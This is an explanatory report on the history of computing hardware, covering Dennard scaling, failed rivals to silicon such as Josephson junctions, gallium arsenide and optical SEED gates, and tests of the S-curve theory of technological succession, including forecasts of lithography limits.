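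IBM used hybrid modules in its System/360 computers, announced in 1964. Each module was a small ceramic plate with printed wiring and resistors, to which machines attached separately made transistors. This removed much of the hand assembly without putting a whole circuit on one piece of silicon. Production of hybrid modules peaked in 1964, according to a Computer History Museum timeline, three years after the first chips went on sale.

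At Texas Instruments, the transistor departments made good profits, particularly from sales to IBM, while the chip department made large losses and had five heads in its first five years. A new transistor usually went into production within six months of a customer choosing it, whereas a chip could take several years and needed a design team three to five times as large.

Discrete transistors were still improving when the chip arrived, but assembling large numbers of them was difficult. The problem was most serious in missiles and spacecraft, where nobody could replace a bad joint. By November 1965, discrete transistors had also lost their price advantage. Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965) lists a Fairchild chip with two logic gates, and therefore at least four transistors, at 99 cents.

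### Dennard's scaling rules

Most chips of the 1960s used junction transistors, but later chips increasingly used the MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor) transistor, which researchers at Bell Laboratories invented in 1959. It controls current with an external electric field, as Shockley had tried to do. A thin layer of oxide separates the silicon from a conducting plate above it, called the gate. Voltage on the gate draws charge to the silicon's surface and opens a channel between two contacts, the source and the drain. MOS transistors were slower than junction transistors but easier to pack together. Etiemble (2022), in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*, says they eventually prevailed mainly because of power consumption, since the usual junction-transistor circuits drew current even when not switching.

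In 1970 IBM wanted chip memory at a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousand times cheaper than its existing main memory. To reach that price, a group under the engineer Robert Dennard needed to shrink an MOS transistor about fivefold. Shortening the channel alone does not work, because the drain voltage then reaches across the channel and starts to turn the transistor on regardless of the gate. Critchlow (1999), who managed the group, recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* that they decided to shrink everything together and keep the electric field constant. They worked out the theory in a few days.

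The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same if engineers divide every length and voltage by the same factor κ (kappa). They must also multiply the concentration of impurities by κ, which shrinks the zones around the source and drain in proportion. The other results follow from standard formulas set out in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974).

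| Quantity | How it depends on the others | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Area | length × width | 1/κ² |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | area ÷ oxide thickness | 1/κ |
| Current | (width ÷ length) × voltage² ÷ oxide thickness | 1/κ |
| Switching delay | capacitance × voltage ÷ current | 1/κ |
| Power per circuit | voltage × current | 1/κ² |
| Power per unit of area | power ÷ area | 1 |
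| Energy per switching operation | power × delay | 1/κ³ |

With κ = 5, a chip of the same size holds 25 times as many circuits, each running five times as fast, and gives off no more heat. The group built transistors with oxide layers 100 and 20 nanometres thick, and after rescaling, the electrical behaviour of the small ones closely matched that of the large ones. Critchlow quotes Dennard recalling that when he presented the work in 1972, the audience laughed at the idea of a 20-nanometre insulator.

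The rules guided the industry for about three decades because shrinking circuits improved density, speed and energy use together, with almost no trade-off. The rules did not depend on the starting size, so engineers could apply them again after each shrink. Reducing lengths to 0.7 times their previous value fit twice as many circuits in the same area and made them about 1.4 times as fast, at the same power per area. Toolmakers and chip designers could therefore plan for the same target years ahead.

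In practice the industry followed the rules loosely. From the early 1970s manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts for at least 15 years while they shrank everything else, because customers had invested heavily in 5-volt parts. Under the same formulas, power per area rises as κ³ when voltage is constant. Chipmakers coped partly by adopting CMOS, a circuit style that pairs opposite types of MOS transistor so that almost no current flows except during switching. Voltages did not fall steadily until the 1990s. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that chips would have melted as transistors were added if voltages had not fallen. That is right over several decades, but chipmakers were able to put off cutting the voltage for a long time.

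Dennard and colleagues also identified two things that do not scale. A thinner wire has more resistance, so signals on long wires do not get faster. The voltage needed to turn a transistor fully off depends on temperature, not size. This second limit helped end this kind of scaling in the mid-2000s.

### The case for a restart

The best evidence for a restart is the price of a single transistor before and after the change. It fell from $10 in 1958 to $2.50 in 1963, or about 28% a year on the logarithmic scale. Kilby noted that $10 bought a chip with over 100 million transistors in 2000. From 1958 to 2000, then, the price per transistor fell about 44% a year on the same scale, roughly 1.6 times the earlier pace. The comparison is rough because the 1958 and 1963 prices may refer to different types of transistor.

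Chips could also go on improving for much longer than discrete transistors, even if they had improved no faster in the 1960s. The price of a discrete transistor cannot fall below the cost of its own package, test and connections, whereas the transistors on a chip share these costs.

The growth in components per chip is misleading evidence, though it looks even stronger. Moore's graph starts with a single component in 1959, so the measure begins with the new technology. Discrete transistors could never have improved on this measure, because each one is a single component.

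### The case against

Engineers took most of the additional steps for making a chip from methods they had already developed to make cheap, reliable transistors, according to *Key Steps to the Integrated Circuit* by Melliar-Smith, Haggan and Troutman. Kilby told the Los Angeles Times that the chip "didn't have much new physics in it". A count of research effort that begins with the chip's invention therefore leaves out the earlier research behind it, as a similar count does for the transistor.

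Research spending also rose steeply. Noyce, in *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, estimated that $2 million of initial government money had led to about $100 million of research and development. For comparison, Phipps puts the entire world market for chips in 1966 at $158 million. If the price of a transistor fell 1.6 times as fast, research productivity rose only if research effort grew by a factor of less than 1.6. No comparable figure exists for discrete transistors, but growth on this scale makes a rise in productivity unlikely.

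Computers themselves improved no faster than they had in the tube and transistor eras. The Control Data 6600 used discrete transistors, and its designer, Seymour Cray, built the Cray-1 of the mid-1970s from chips. The 6600 executed about three million instructions a second and cost $6 million to $10 million. The Cray-1 could perform up to 160 million arithmetic operations a second and cost about $6 million. If the price is treated as unchanged, performance per dollar improved by 33 to 40% a year over the ten to twelve years between them, and adjusting for inflation adds about five points. These figures overstate the improvement because they compare the Cray-1's peak rate with the 6600's ordinary rate. The Cray-1's clock ran eight times faster, and much of the remaining gain came from a design that applied one operation to a long row of numbers.

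### The slowdown of the 1970s

Nordhaus's price series is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the idea that the chip restored the returns to research, because progress slowed in the chip's first two decades and peaked only after 1985. If the chip had restored those returns, the fastest gains should have come at the beginning, unless research effort rose quickly enough to offset the later decline in returns.

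Part of the slowdown could be an artefact of Nordhaus's change from formulas to test programs around 1975, since joining the two sets of estimates poorly would distort the growth rates on either side. But his index grew at almost the same pace as simple addition speed from 1900 to 1978, so the join is unlikely to explain a slowdown that had begun by then.

A more plausible explanation is that cheaper components took time to make computers cheaper. Early chips held a few gates each, so a computer still needed thousands of them, along with boards, cabinets and a separate memory. IBM decided only in January 1968 to drop magnetic memory development in favour of chips, and began shipping large machines with chip memory in volume in early 1971. The first microprocessor, the Intel 4004 of 1971, ran at 750,000 cycles a second, while the 6600 had run at ten million several years earlier. While chips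 were a small part of a computer's cost, even a very rapid fall in their price reduced the total only slightly. The saving became large once a fast processor fitted on one chip. This would explain both the slow progress of the 1970s and the fast progress of the decade after 1985, though nobody has tested it against a breakdown of computer costs.

The later acceleration also had causes other than smaller transistors. Between 1986 and 2003, by Etiemble's figures, the transistor channels in Intel's processors became 11 times shorter, which under Dennard's rules should have made the processors 11 times faster. Their clock speed rose 200-fold and their performance about 1,000-fold. Some of the difference came from using higher voltages than the rules allowed. Much of the rest came from processor design, as engineers divided each instruction into shorter steps and ran several instructions at once.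 They could do this because chips now held far more transistors than a basic processor needed.

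## Early rivals that failed to replace silicon, 1965 to 1995

The transistor and the integrated circuit each displaced a technology that was still improving. Between 1965 and 1995, engineers tried to do the same to the silicon chip with superconducting switches called Josephson junctions, transistors made of gallium arsenide, and gates that computed with light. Backers of each expected it to compute faster than silicon could, but none replaced silicon in ordinary computers.

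Josephson junctions and optical gates would have been new paradigms, because they rely on different physics. Gallium arsenide would have been only a sub-paradigm, because it changed the material but kept the transistor and the printed circuit.

### Looking for a successor before silicon had failed

Silicon was improving quickly when this research began. The historian Edward Constant called such a situation a "presumptive anomaly", in which engineers look for a replacement because they expect the existing technology to fail under future conditions or expect a different one to do far better. *Cold numbers* (De Liso, Filatrella and colleagues, 2019) recounts Constant's example, the jet engine. From the mid-1920s to the mid-1940s, piston engines became ten times as powerful and aircraft speeds doubled to 400 miles an hour. But aerodynamic theory implied that propellers would work badly near the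 speed of sound, about 770 miles an hour at sea level. Engineers began work on jets while aircraft flew at no more than about half that speed.

Silicon was expected to fail because of heat. In 1980 Wilhelm Anacker, who ran IBM's Josephson project, estimated that a large computer carrying out 250 million instructions a second would give off about 20 kilowatts if built from the best semiconductor circuits, too much to remove from tightly packed chips. The same computer would give off less than 10 watts if built from Josephson junctions.

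Some engineers also expected silicon to cost more than its rivals. Early Josephson junctions used cheap lead, and a 1967 analysis assumed that semiconductor parts would eventually cost more than superconducting ones. But by the mid-1970s a transistor cost $0.004.

### Keyes's criteria for a logic device

In 1985 Robert Keyes, a physicist at IBM, listed what a switch must do to be useful in a computer. Spencer (1986) summarised the list in *computer devices*, a message to an online discussion group. The list starts from manufacturing. A computer needs so many switches that a factory has to make thousands at a time, and they will all differ slightly. Switches also change with age and temperature, so circuits must work with imperfect parts.

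This makes amplification essential. If each gate passed on 90% of the signal it received, only 35% would remain after ten gates. Each gate must therefore restore a weakened 1 to full strength, and it needs plenty of gain (output strength relative to input) to do so reliably when the parts vary.

Keyes also required that a gate's output not disturb its input, that one output drive several gates, and that one gate accept several inputs. The switch should turn off as well as on without a separate reset. It should invert a signal, turning 1 into 0, because AND and OR gates alone cannot produce every logical function. It should also be fast and small and use little power.

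Spencer reports that silicon transistors meet these requirements well. Keyes published the list two years after IBM gave up on Josephson computers, so it explains failures better than it would have predicted them. Mody (2016) points out in *Between research and development* that in 1975 Keyes had called Josephson devices the most likely route to a much larger and faster computer. In 1985 Keyes wrote that such limits "must be discovered by expensive experience".

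### Josephson junctions

A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by an insulating layer thin enough for pairs of electrons to cross. Up to a critical current, they cross without any voltage across the junction, which represents 0. A larger current, or a small magnetic field from a nearby wire, makes a few millivolts appear across the junction, which represents 1.

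According to Hayakawa's *Josephson computer technology* (1986), Josephson gates switched in less than 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and used a few microwatts each, about a thousandth of the power semiconductor gates used. Low power would also make the whole computer faster, because gates that gave off less heat could sit closer together, and conventional computers spent more than 40% of each cycle waiting for signals to travel between parts.

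IBM had already tried one superconducting switch, the cryotron. About 100 people were developing it at the end of 1956, but it proved up to 100 times slower than expected, and IBM stopped work on it in 1965. By then Juri Matisoo, an IBM researcher, had begun to study Josephson junctions, using equipment left over from the cryotron work. The Josephson project grew to about 125 people and $20 million a year in the early 1980s. The US National Security Agency, which wanted faster codebreaking, paid about a quarter.

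Mody estimates the total cost at about $250 million in 2016 dollars, while a source that De Liso and colleagues quote gives $300 million without adjusting for inflation. The second figure would require about 15 years of spending at the peak rate, which is hard to believe because the project had only one researcher until 1967.

IBM's superconducting logic circuits worked. *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) reports delays as short as 13 picoseconds per gate in circuits with 2.5-micrometre features. Silicon CMOS did not reach similar delays until its 90-nanometre generation, in the early 2000s. IBM also connected three chips into a model of a computer's slowest signal path, which ran correctly with a cycle of 3.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). But the memory chip was late, so the team replaced it with a wire that delayed the signal by one nanosecond.

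Three physical problems made a complete computer difficult to build. The first was that a junction stays in its voltage state until the supply current falls nearly to zero. IBM therefore reversed the supply after every cycle to reset all the gates. If the current reversed too quickly, a gate occasionally jumped straight into the opposite voltage state, a fault called punchthrough. Slower reversals made this rarer but took up more of the cycle, so a cycle much below one nanosecond seemed impractical, however fast the gates were.

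Random thermal motion also limited how far engineers could shrink the gates. It can switch a junction by accident, and the risk grows as the critical current falls. IBM's gates had critical currents of about 400 microamps with 5-micrometre features and 200 with 2.5-micrometre ones. The practical minimum was about 100 microamps, so engineers could halve the features only once more before the current had to stay fixed. Each further halving would then put the same heat into a quarter of the area, whereas Dennard's rules kept heat per unit area constant in silicon.

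Memory was the hardest problem. IBM stored a bit as a current circulating in a superconducting loop, which can hold magnetic flux only in whole units of a fixed size. Because that unit does not shrink with the loop, it limited how small a memory cell could be. The circuits that selected and read the cells also needed very precise timing. IBM wanted a chip that held about 4,000 bits and delivered any of them within a nanosecond, but never produced a reliable design.

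Cooling was more disputed. Liquid helium removes only about 0.6 watts per square centimetre, or 0.15 watts from a chip 5 millimetres square. That allows about 50,000 gates at three microwatts each. Hayakawa considered this enough, while Keyes thought poor cooling cancelled too much of the speed advantage.

IBM twice asked Emerson Pugh, a physicist and manager, to compare Josephson technology with silicon. In 1980 Pugh's committee forecast 15 years of progress in silicon bipolar transistors, then the fastest kind. It concluded that a Josephson chip might one day be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip at the same power. It also found that silicon circuits had shrunk without the expected heat problem. Twelve of the fifteen members of a later task force voted to cancel the Josephson program.

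Joseph Logue, one of the other three, thought that poor management might be hiding the technology's potential, and ran the project for two years. His team set up a production line that met most of its targets for uniform junctions, answering critics who had said nobody could make such thin barriers precisely enough. But by 1983 the expected speed advantage was only about threefold at launch and likely to shrink. IBM ended the project on 23 September. Mody found that its veterans still disagree on whether memory, punchthrough or the progress of silicon was the main reason.

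Japan continued work on superconducting Josephson computers until about 1990. The government's Electrotechnical Laboratory spent nearly $135 million, and Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC contributed matching funds. Japanese researchers replaced IBM's soft lead alloys, which changed even in storage, with hard niobium compounds. In 1988 Fujitsu demonstrated a 4,000-bit memory and a simple processor that ran at 1.1 billion cycles a second. *A multichip superconducting microcomputer ETL-JC1* (Takada, Nakagawa and colleagues, 1991) described the first Josephson computer to run a program from its own memory chip, which held about 1,000 bits. But by 1988 IBM had a 5,000-bit silicon memory chip that responded in under a nanosecond at room temperature. Later superconducting designs avoid the reset problem by using brief magnetic pulses.

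### Gallium arsenide

Gallium arsenide is a semiconductor in which electrons move about six times as easily as in silicon when the electric field is weak, so a transistor of the same size can switch faster. It also needs no helium cooling. IBM's 1983 comparison included gallium arsenide, and Japan studied it as another possible successor to silicon.

Gallium arsenide's main weakness was that it forms no natural oxide comparable to silicon dioxide, which sealed the junctions in Hoerni's planar process and insulates the gate of an MOS transistor. Designers usually placed the metal gate directly on the semiconductor instead. Current leaks through such a gate if its voltage rises too far, which leaves only a narrow voltage range between off and on. The voltage at which each transistor turns on must therefore be very uniform. Spencer notes that this voltage depended closely on the composition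 and thickness of a single layer.

Gallium arsenide also had no practical equivalent of CMOS. One transistor in each CMOS pair relies on holes, which move no more easily in gallium arsenide than in silicon. That transistor would have lacked the material's speed advantage, so most designers used only transistors that rely on electrons. The resulting circuits drew current even when idle.

Making transistors smaller, the main way to improve silicon, also reduced the speed advantage of replacing it. A shorter transistor has a stronger electric field, and in a strong field electrons reach a top speed that is similar in both materials.

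Gallium arsenide wafers were expensive and brittle, and released arsenic when heated. They were also smaller than silicon wafers. In the early 1990s they were typically 75 or 100 millimetres across, while silicon plants used wafers of 150 or 200 millimetres. A wafer twice as wide holds about four times as many chips for a similar number of processing steps.

Seymour Cray, who had designed the Control Data 6600 and the Cray-1, chose gallium arsenide for the Cray-3. Its 16 processors were meant to perform a total of 16 billion operations a second, with a clock cycle of about two nanoseconds. In 1989 his company, Cray Research, moved the project into a separate firm and kept a silicon machine, the C90. The C90 reached the same peak speed in 1991 with a clock about half as fast, because each processor did more per cycle. That year the Cray-3's first customer, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory,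 cancelled its order. Only one complete Cray-3 reached a user, on loan to the National Center for Atmospheric Research in 1993, and Cray's new firm filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

The Cray-3's failure was only partly due to gallium arsenide. Its extremely dense packaging was also hard to assemble, and demand for supercomputers weakened after the Cold War. But the C90, which used silicon, shows that faster transistors did not guarantee a faster computer.

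Gallium arsenide succeeded in applications where silicon performed poorly. It amplifies high-frequency radio signals well, and manufacturers later used it for that purpose in mobile phones. It also turns current into light efficiently, which silicon barely does, so they used it in the lasers of compact disc players. Neither use requires millions of matching transistors on one chip.

### Optical logic

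Beams of light pass through one another without interacting. This makes light good for carrying many signals at once but awkward for logic, in which one signal has to control another. An optical gate needs a material that one beam can change enough to affect a second beam. Time's *Harnessing The Speed of Light* reported in 1990 that IBM had spent four years and $100 million on laser switches, which used too much energy and often overheated.

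Researchers at Bell Laboratories developed a more practical device in the 1980s, the self-electro-optic effect device, or SEED. It contains very thin alternating layers of gallium arsenide and a related compound. A voltage across the layers changes how much light they absorb, and light that they absorb produces a current. *Multiple Quantum-Well Technology Takes SEED* (1993) explains how two of these devices, connected in series, work as a switch:

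1. Two weak beams carry the input, one to each device. The signal is 1 or 0 depending on which beam is brighter.
2. The brighter beam produces more current in its device, which moves most of the supply voltage to the other one.
3. The device with less voltage becomes darker and the other becomes clearer. The pair then holds this state.
4. Two strong beams of equal power read the state. In a typical pair, the clear device reflects about 50% of the light and the dark one about 15%.

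The strong reading beams provide the gain because they can make the output much brighter than the input that set the switch. Loss in the lenses does little harm because it affects both beams about equally. Miller (2010), in *Are optical transistors the logical next step?*, judged that only this device had ever met the basic criteria well enough for large logic systems. Miller invented the original SEED and so may favor it, but he gives specific reasons why other designs failed. Many produced light of the wrong wavelength or beam shape to drive another gate, so engineers could not connect them in sequence. Others had too little gain, or worked only at one exact setting.

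In early 1990 a Bell Laboratories team under Alan Huang demonstrated an optical processor after five years' work. *Optical Digital Computers* (1990) describes four arrays of SEED pairs and says the team was using 6-by-8 arrays. *Time* reported that the processor could only count and had no permanent memory, but that its technology might lead to computers 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as contemporary supercomputers. Joseph Goodman, a pioneer of the field, expected the first commercial general-purpose optical computer "between the year 2000 and infinity".

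The arrays grew quickly, from 128 devices in 1988 to 32,768 in 1991. Switching energy was harder to reduce. Switching took about 5.9 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per square micrometre, or roughly 590 femtojoules for a device 10 micrometres on a side. At two billion operations a second, the highest rate the team reached, each device would need over a milliwatt of light, and a 64-by-32 array would need about 2.4 watts. The team reported that it lacked the laser power to drive a large array at that rate.

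This was close to the energy silicon used at the time. A 5-volt silicon gate that charges 50 femtofarads, a plausible figure for about 1990, uses roughly 1,250 femtojoules. By 2010, according to Miller, silicon logic needed only a few femtojoules per operation. A SEED of one square micrometre, close to the smallest spot its light could form, would still have needed about six femtojoules at the original voltage, not counting the reading beams or losses in the lasers.

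For optical gates, energy use mattered more than switching speed. Stanford University's *Optical logic?* explains that transistors can already switch in picoseconds, but a large chip would melt if all its gates ran that fast. A faster optical gate therefore gives no advantage in a large system unless it also uses less energy.

Supporters of optics increasingly proposed it as a complement to silicon. The US Defense Department's Advisory Group on Electron Devices (1991), in *High-Speed Optical Processing*, considered which tasks optics could take over in military systems that remained largely electronic. The 1993 SEED article likewise recommended electronics for processing and light for communication. Light has an advantage in communication because sending it does not require charging the whole length of a wire.

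### Physics and the moving target

The table applies Keyes's criteria to the rivals, using Spencer's summary and the results from IBM and Bell Laboratories.

| Criterion | Josephson (IBM's design) | Gallium arsenide | Most optical gates of 1985 | SEED pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates uneven manufacture | poorly | poorly | poorly | adequately |
| Enough gain to restore signals | little to spare | yes | no | yes, from reading beams |
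| Output does not disturb input | yes, with magnetic control | yes | no | yes |
| One output drives several gates | yes, within tight limits | yes | rarely | yes |
| Switches both ways without a reset | no | yes | rarely | needs a preset for logic |
| Can invert a signal | no | yes | some designs | yes |
| Practical energy use and cooling | low energy, weak cooling | draws current when idle | high energy | needs powerful lasers |

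Physics alone explains why most optical gates failed. Miller (1990) wrote in *Device requirements for digital optical processing* that few of the effects that let light control light are strong enough. These gates would have made poor computers even if silicon had stopped improving. Gallium arsenide passes most of the tests, and it could probably have served as a general-purpose technology if silicon had not existed. It lost to silicon because silicon was easier to manufacture and still improving.

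A rival's lead over silicon could disappear within years as silicon improved. If a rival starts a times better and does not improve, while silicon improves at a logarithmic rate of g a year, the lead lasts ln(a)/g years. Nordhaus's rate of improvement in price-performance was 22% a year for 1975–1985 and 74% for the following decade. At the first rate, a tenfold lead lasts about ten years and a threefold lead about five. At the second, they last about three years and about eighteen months respectively. The comparison is rough because these rates measure price-performance rather than speed, but IBM worked on Josephson computers for almost twenty years, longer than any of these leads would have lasted.

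IBM had reason to expect Josephson circuits to improve as fast as silicon and so keep their lead, because factories could print junctions and transistors with the same tools. But thermal noise and the fixed unit of magnetic flux prevented Josephson circuits from continuing to benefit from finer printing. The Josephson computer failed because of these physical limits and because silicon kept improving. The project was also small, and Logue remarked that 125 people could not compete with the thousands around the world who were improving silicon. De Liso and colleagues found no sign that the Josephson project had itself caused silicon to improve faster.

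IBM's prediction about heat proved correct for the bipolar silicon circuits it was using, which became too hot to improve much further about a decade after the Josephson project ended. CMOS circuits, which wasted far less power, replaced them. Etiemble adds that bipolar circuits were also much harder to integrate. IBM moved its computers to MOS transistors in the 1990s, with help from Carl Anderson, a veteran of the Josephson project. CMOS, a sub-paradigm of silicon, therefore resolved the presumptive anomaly without a new paradigm.

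## The S-curve theory of technological succession and its tests, 1982 to 2016

While IBM was deciding whether Josephson circuits would overtake silicon, economists and management consultants were developing a general theory of how one technology replaces another. If the theory is right, engineers can predict when progress in silicon will stall and how a successor will develop.

### The theory

The economist Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, proposed that engineers in a field share a technological paradigm, a common idea of which problems to solve and how. Most progress follows a trajectory within that paradigm, and new paradigms rarely emerge.

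Richard Foster, a management consultant, described the trajectory as an S-curve in his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, which plotted a technology's performance against the research effort spent on it. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) explains why the curve should have this shape. At first researchers are mostly learning, and performance hardly improves. Then they exploit what they have learned, and progress is rapid. Finally the technology nears its physical limits, and each further gain takes more effort. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) recounts one of Foster's examples, the sailing ship. However much builders refine the ship, the efficiency with which sails turn wind into motion limits its speed.

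In the standard picture, a new technology has its own S-curve, which starts below the old technology's curve, crosses it once and ends higher. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later described the history of computing as a series of such curves.

The theory implies that firms should move research from silicon to a successor when silicon's gains per unit of effort begin to fall, even if the successor still performs worse. Once the successor reached the steep part of its curve, the same research would produce more progress than it would in silicon, so returns would rise again. Poor early results would not count against a candidate, which makes failure hard to recognise. Supporters of Josephson junctions or optical gates could always reply that their technology was still on the flat early part of its curve.

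The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic equation,

dP/dE = k · P · (1 − P/L)

where P is performance, E is cumulative research effort, L is the ceiling and k sets the initial pace. Dividing both sides by P gives the proportional gain per unit of effort, k(1 − P/L). This is the growth equation with λ = 1, β = 0 and a ceiling. On a logistic curve, then, the slow start exists only in absolute terms. Going from 1 to 2 is a smaller gain than going from 100 to 200, but both are doublings and both take about the same effort if the ceiling is far away. Measured as this report measures it, research productivity is highest at the beginning, and moving to a new curve with a much higher ceiling and the same k is a full restart.

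Chip density does not fit a single logistic curve. On such a curve, research productivity has halved by the time the technology reaches half its ceiling, when only one more doubling is possible. According to figures from Bloom and colleagues, for decades chip density doubled about five times for each halving of research productivity. A defender of the theory can reply that each generation of chips has its own curve, but in that case the new curves did not fully restore the returns, since research productivity kept falling across generations.

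### How well the shape fits

Marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve theory in 2005 on 14 technologies in four markets. They found sharp jumps in performance separated by long plateaus, and rival technologies that overtook each other more than once or never. In computer monitors, for example, liquid-crystal screens overtook cathode ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and took the lead for good in 2001. In *Demystifying Disruption* (2011), Sood and Tellis reported similar results for 36 technologies in seven markets, where many rivals coexisted without one displacing the other.

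Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned the steps into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. It estimates how long a technology will stay at its present level and how large the next improvement will be, based on the histories of that technology and others. The data cover 25 technologies and 804 technology-years in six markets, including street lamps and car batteries. Each year's performance is that of the best product on sale, judged by one measure such as bytes per square inch. The researchers held back the last five years of each series and compared several models' forecasts for those years.

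| Forecasting model | Shape of path | Median error, using performance history only | Median error, adding data such as year of introduction and number of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Moore's Law) | steady growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| No change | flat | 0.24 | – |
| Step And Wait | steps and plateaus | 0.20 | 0.13 |

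The errors are on a logarithmic scale, so 0.27 means that a forecast was typically wrong by about 30%. Assuming no progress gave slightly better forecasts than the logistic equation, which counts against the S-curve. But five years is a short test, and some of these technologies rarely changed. In the model, the average wait between improvements is almost 20 years for incandescent lamps. For magnetic storage, which is much closer to computing, it is 15 months, so its path is nearly smooth. The sample also contains no processors.

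A more basic difficulty is that Sood and colleagues had no data on research spending. They tested curves of performance against time, whereas Foster's curve plots performance against effort. A plateau could therefore mean that research no longer improved performance or that firms had stopped doing it. The lack of spending data also affects their finding that more recent technologies improved faster, in larger steps and with shorter waits. This seems to show that new technologies restored the returns to research, but Sood and colleagues had expected it partly because recent decades had more researchers, more money and better tools.

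In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), the business scholar Clayton Christensen examined disk drives and found that new firms had an advantage when a switch in technology changed the arrangement of the parts, but not when it changed a component. According to Henderson, Christensen's work also showed that components improved dramatically and unexpectedly. A firm that predicted a technology's limit could make the prediction come true by moving its money to a competing technology.

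### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

To use the theory, a manager has to know where the ceiling is. The table shows two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000. Both start at 1 and at first double with each unit of research effort.

| Units of effort | Performance, ceiling 1,000 | Performance, ceiling 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
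| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 1.01 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 999 | 9,906 | 9.9 |

After a sixty-fold improvement, the curves are still only 6% apart. Nordhaus's two measures of a single Dell computer differed by about 15%, so a 6% gap would not be detectable in data of that quality. The difference becomes unmistakable at about ten units, when the technology with the lower ceiling has only one doubling left. That is very late to begin work on a successor. IBM, for example, spent almost twenty years on Josephson circuits without completing a computer.

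Even a visible slowdown can be a misleading sign that a technology is near its limit. In Nordhaus's series, the cost of computing fell more slowly in each successive decade between 1945 and 1985, then fell faster in the following decade than in any other on record. Anyone who fitted an S-curve to the series in 1985 would have concluded that electronic computing was nearing its ceiling.

### Optical lithography beyond its predicted limits

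To solve this problem, Foster proposed working out the ceiling from physics instead of fitting a curve. Engineers tried this for photolithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on a wafer, and were repeatedly wrong.

Henderson collected research costs for every commercial project to develop a lithography machine between 1962 and 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people. In hindsight, the S-curve describes the record well. The smallest printable feature shrank slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as person-years of effort accumulated. But experts had been predicting since 1977 that X-rays or electron beams, which have much shorter wavelengths, would replace ordinary optics in lithography.

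Their prediction rested on two formulas:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / NA

depth of focus = k₂ × wavelength / NA²

Resolution is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print, so a smaller figure is better. NA, the numerical aperture, measures the effective size of the lens. Depth of focus is how far the wafer's surface can be out of position before the image blurs. The factor k₁ depends on the lens, the light-sensitive resist and the manufacturer's control of the process.

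In the late 1970s experts took k₁ to be about 1 and k₂ to be 0.5. Manufacturers wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. With these values, depth of focus divided by resolution is 0.5/NA, so NA could not exceed 0.5/3, or 0.167. The shortest practical wavelength seemed to be about 0.24 micrometres. The resolution limit was therefore 0.24/0.167, or 1.44 micrometres.

| Assumptions, all with a wavelength of 0.24 micrometres | NA | k₁ | Limit (micrometres) |
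|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of about 1980 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses; depth of focus need only equal resolution | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Also better resists and process control, in production | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| The same, in research laboratories | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

The formulas were correct, but their inputs were based on the machines and factories of the time. The leading machines of the 1970s used mirrors, which made it very hard to raise the numerical aperture above 0.167. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon then made lenses that engineers had thought impossible five years earlier. Meanwhile, chipmakers learned to work with a much smaller depth of focus.

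By 1994 experts had lowered their estimate of optical lithography's limit to about 0.20 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years. IBM alone had already spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. But optical machines reached 0.13 micrometres in 2001.

Some predicted limits are firmer than this one. The fixed unit of magnetic flux that limited IBM's Josephson memory is a constant of nature that no supplier could improve. A forecast based on such a constant deserves more trust than one that depends on how good lenses and factories can become.

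### How long a replacement takes

In the standard S-curve theory, a new technology takes over once its performance passes the old one's. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, tested this on ten new generations of lithography machine that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. From its first sale, each could print finer features than the leading generation, and this was the measure that mattered most to customers. Any earlier period of inferiority would have passed in the laboratory. Even so, some took over within a few years, while others never did.

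Adner and Kapoor attribute the difference to supporting technologies. A new machine was of little use until suppliers had masks and resists that worked with it, and in the meantime the old machines might improve. The table gives the time between a generation's first sale and the year it outsold the one it was replacing. Most of the generations' names refer to the light source. G-line and I-line are wavelengths of 436 and 365 nanometres, and immersion machines put liquid between the lens and the wafer.

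| New masks or resists needed? | Could the old generation still improve much? | New generation | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | No | Proximity, projection, G-line, 193 nm immersion | 3 years on average |
| Few | Yes | I-line | 7 years |
| Many | No | Electron beam, X-ray | never |
| Many | Yes | 248 nm, 193 nm, 157 nm | 11 years for 248 nm; never for 157 nm |

The 248-nanometre machines went on sale in 1988, but existing resists did not work properly at that wavelength. Research papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales rose sharply as the number of papers fell. During the wait, a new kind of mask improved the resolution of I-line machines from 500 to 350 nanometres.

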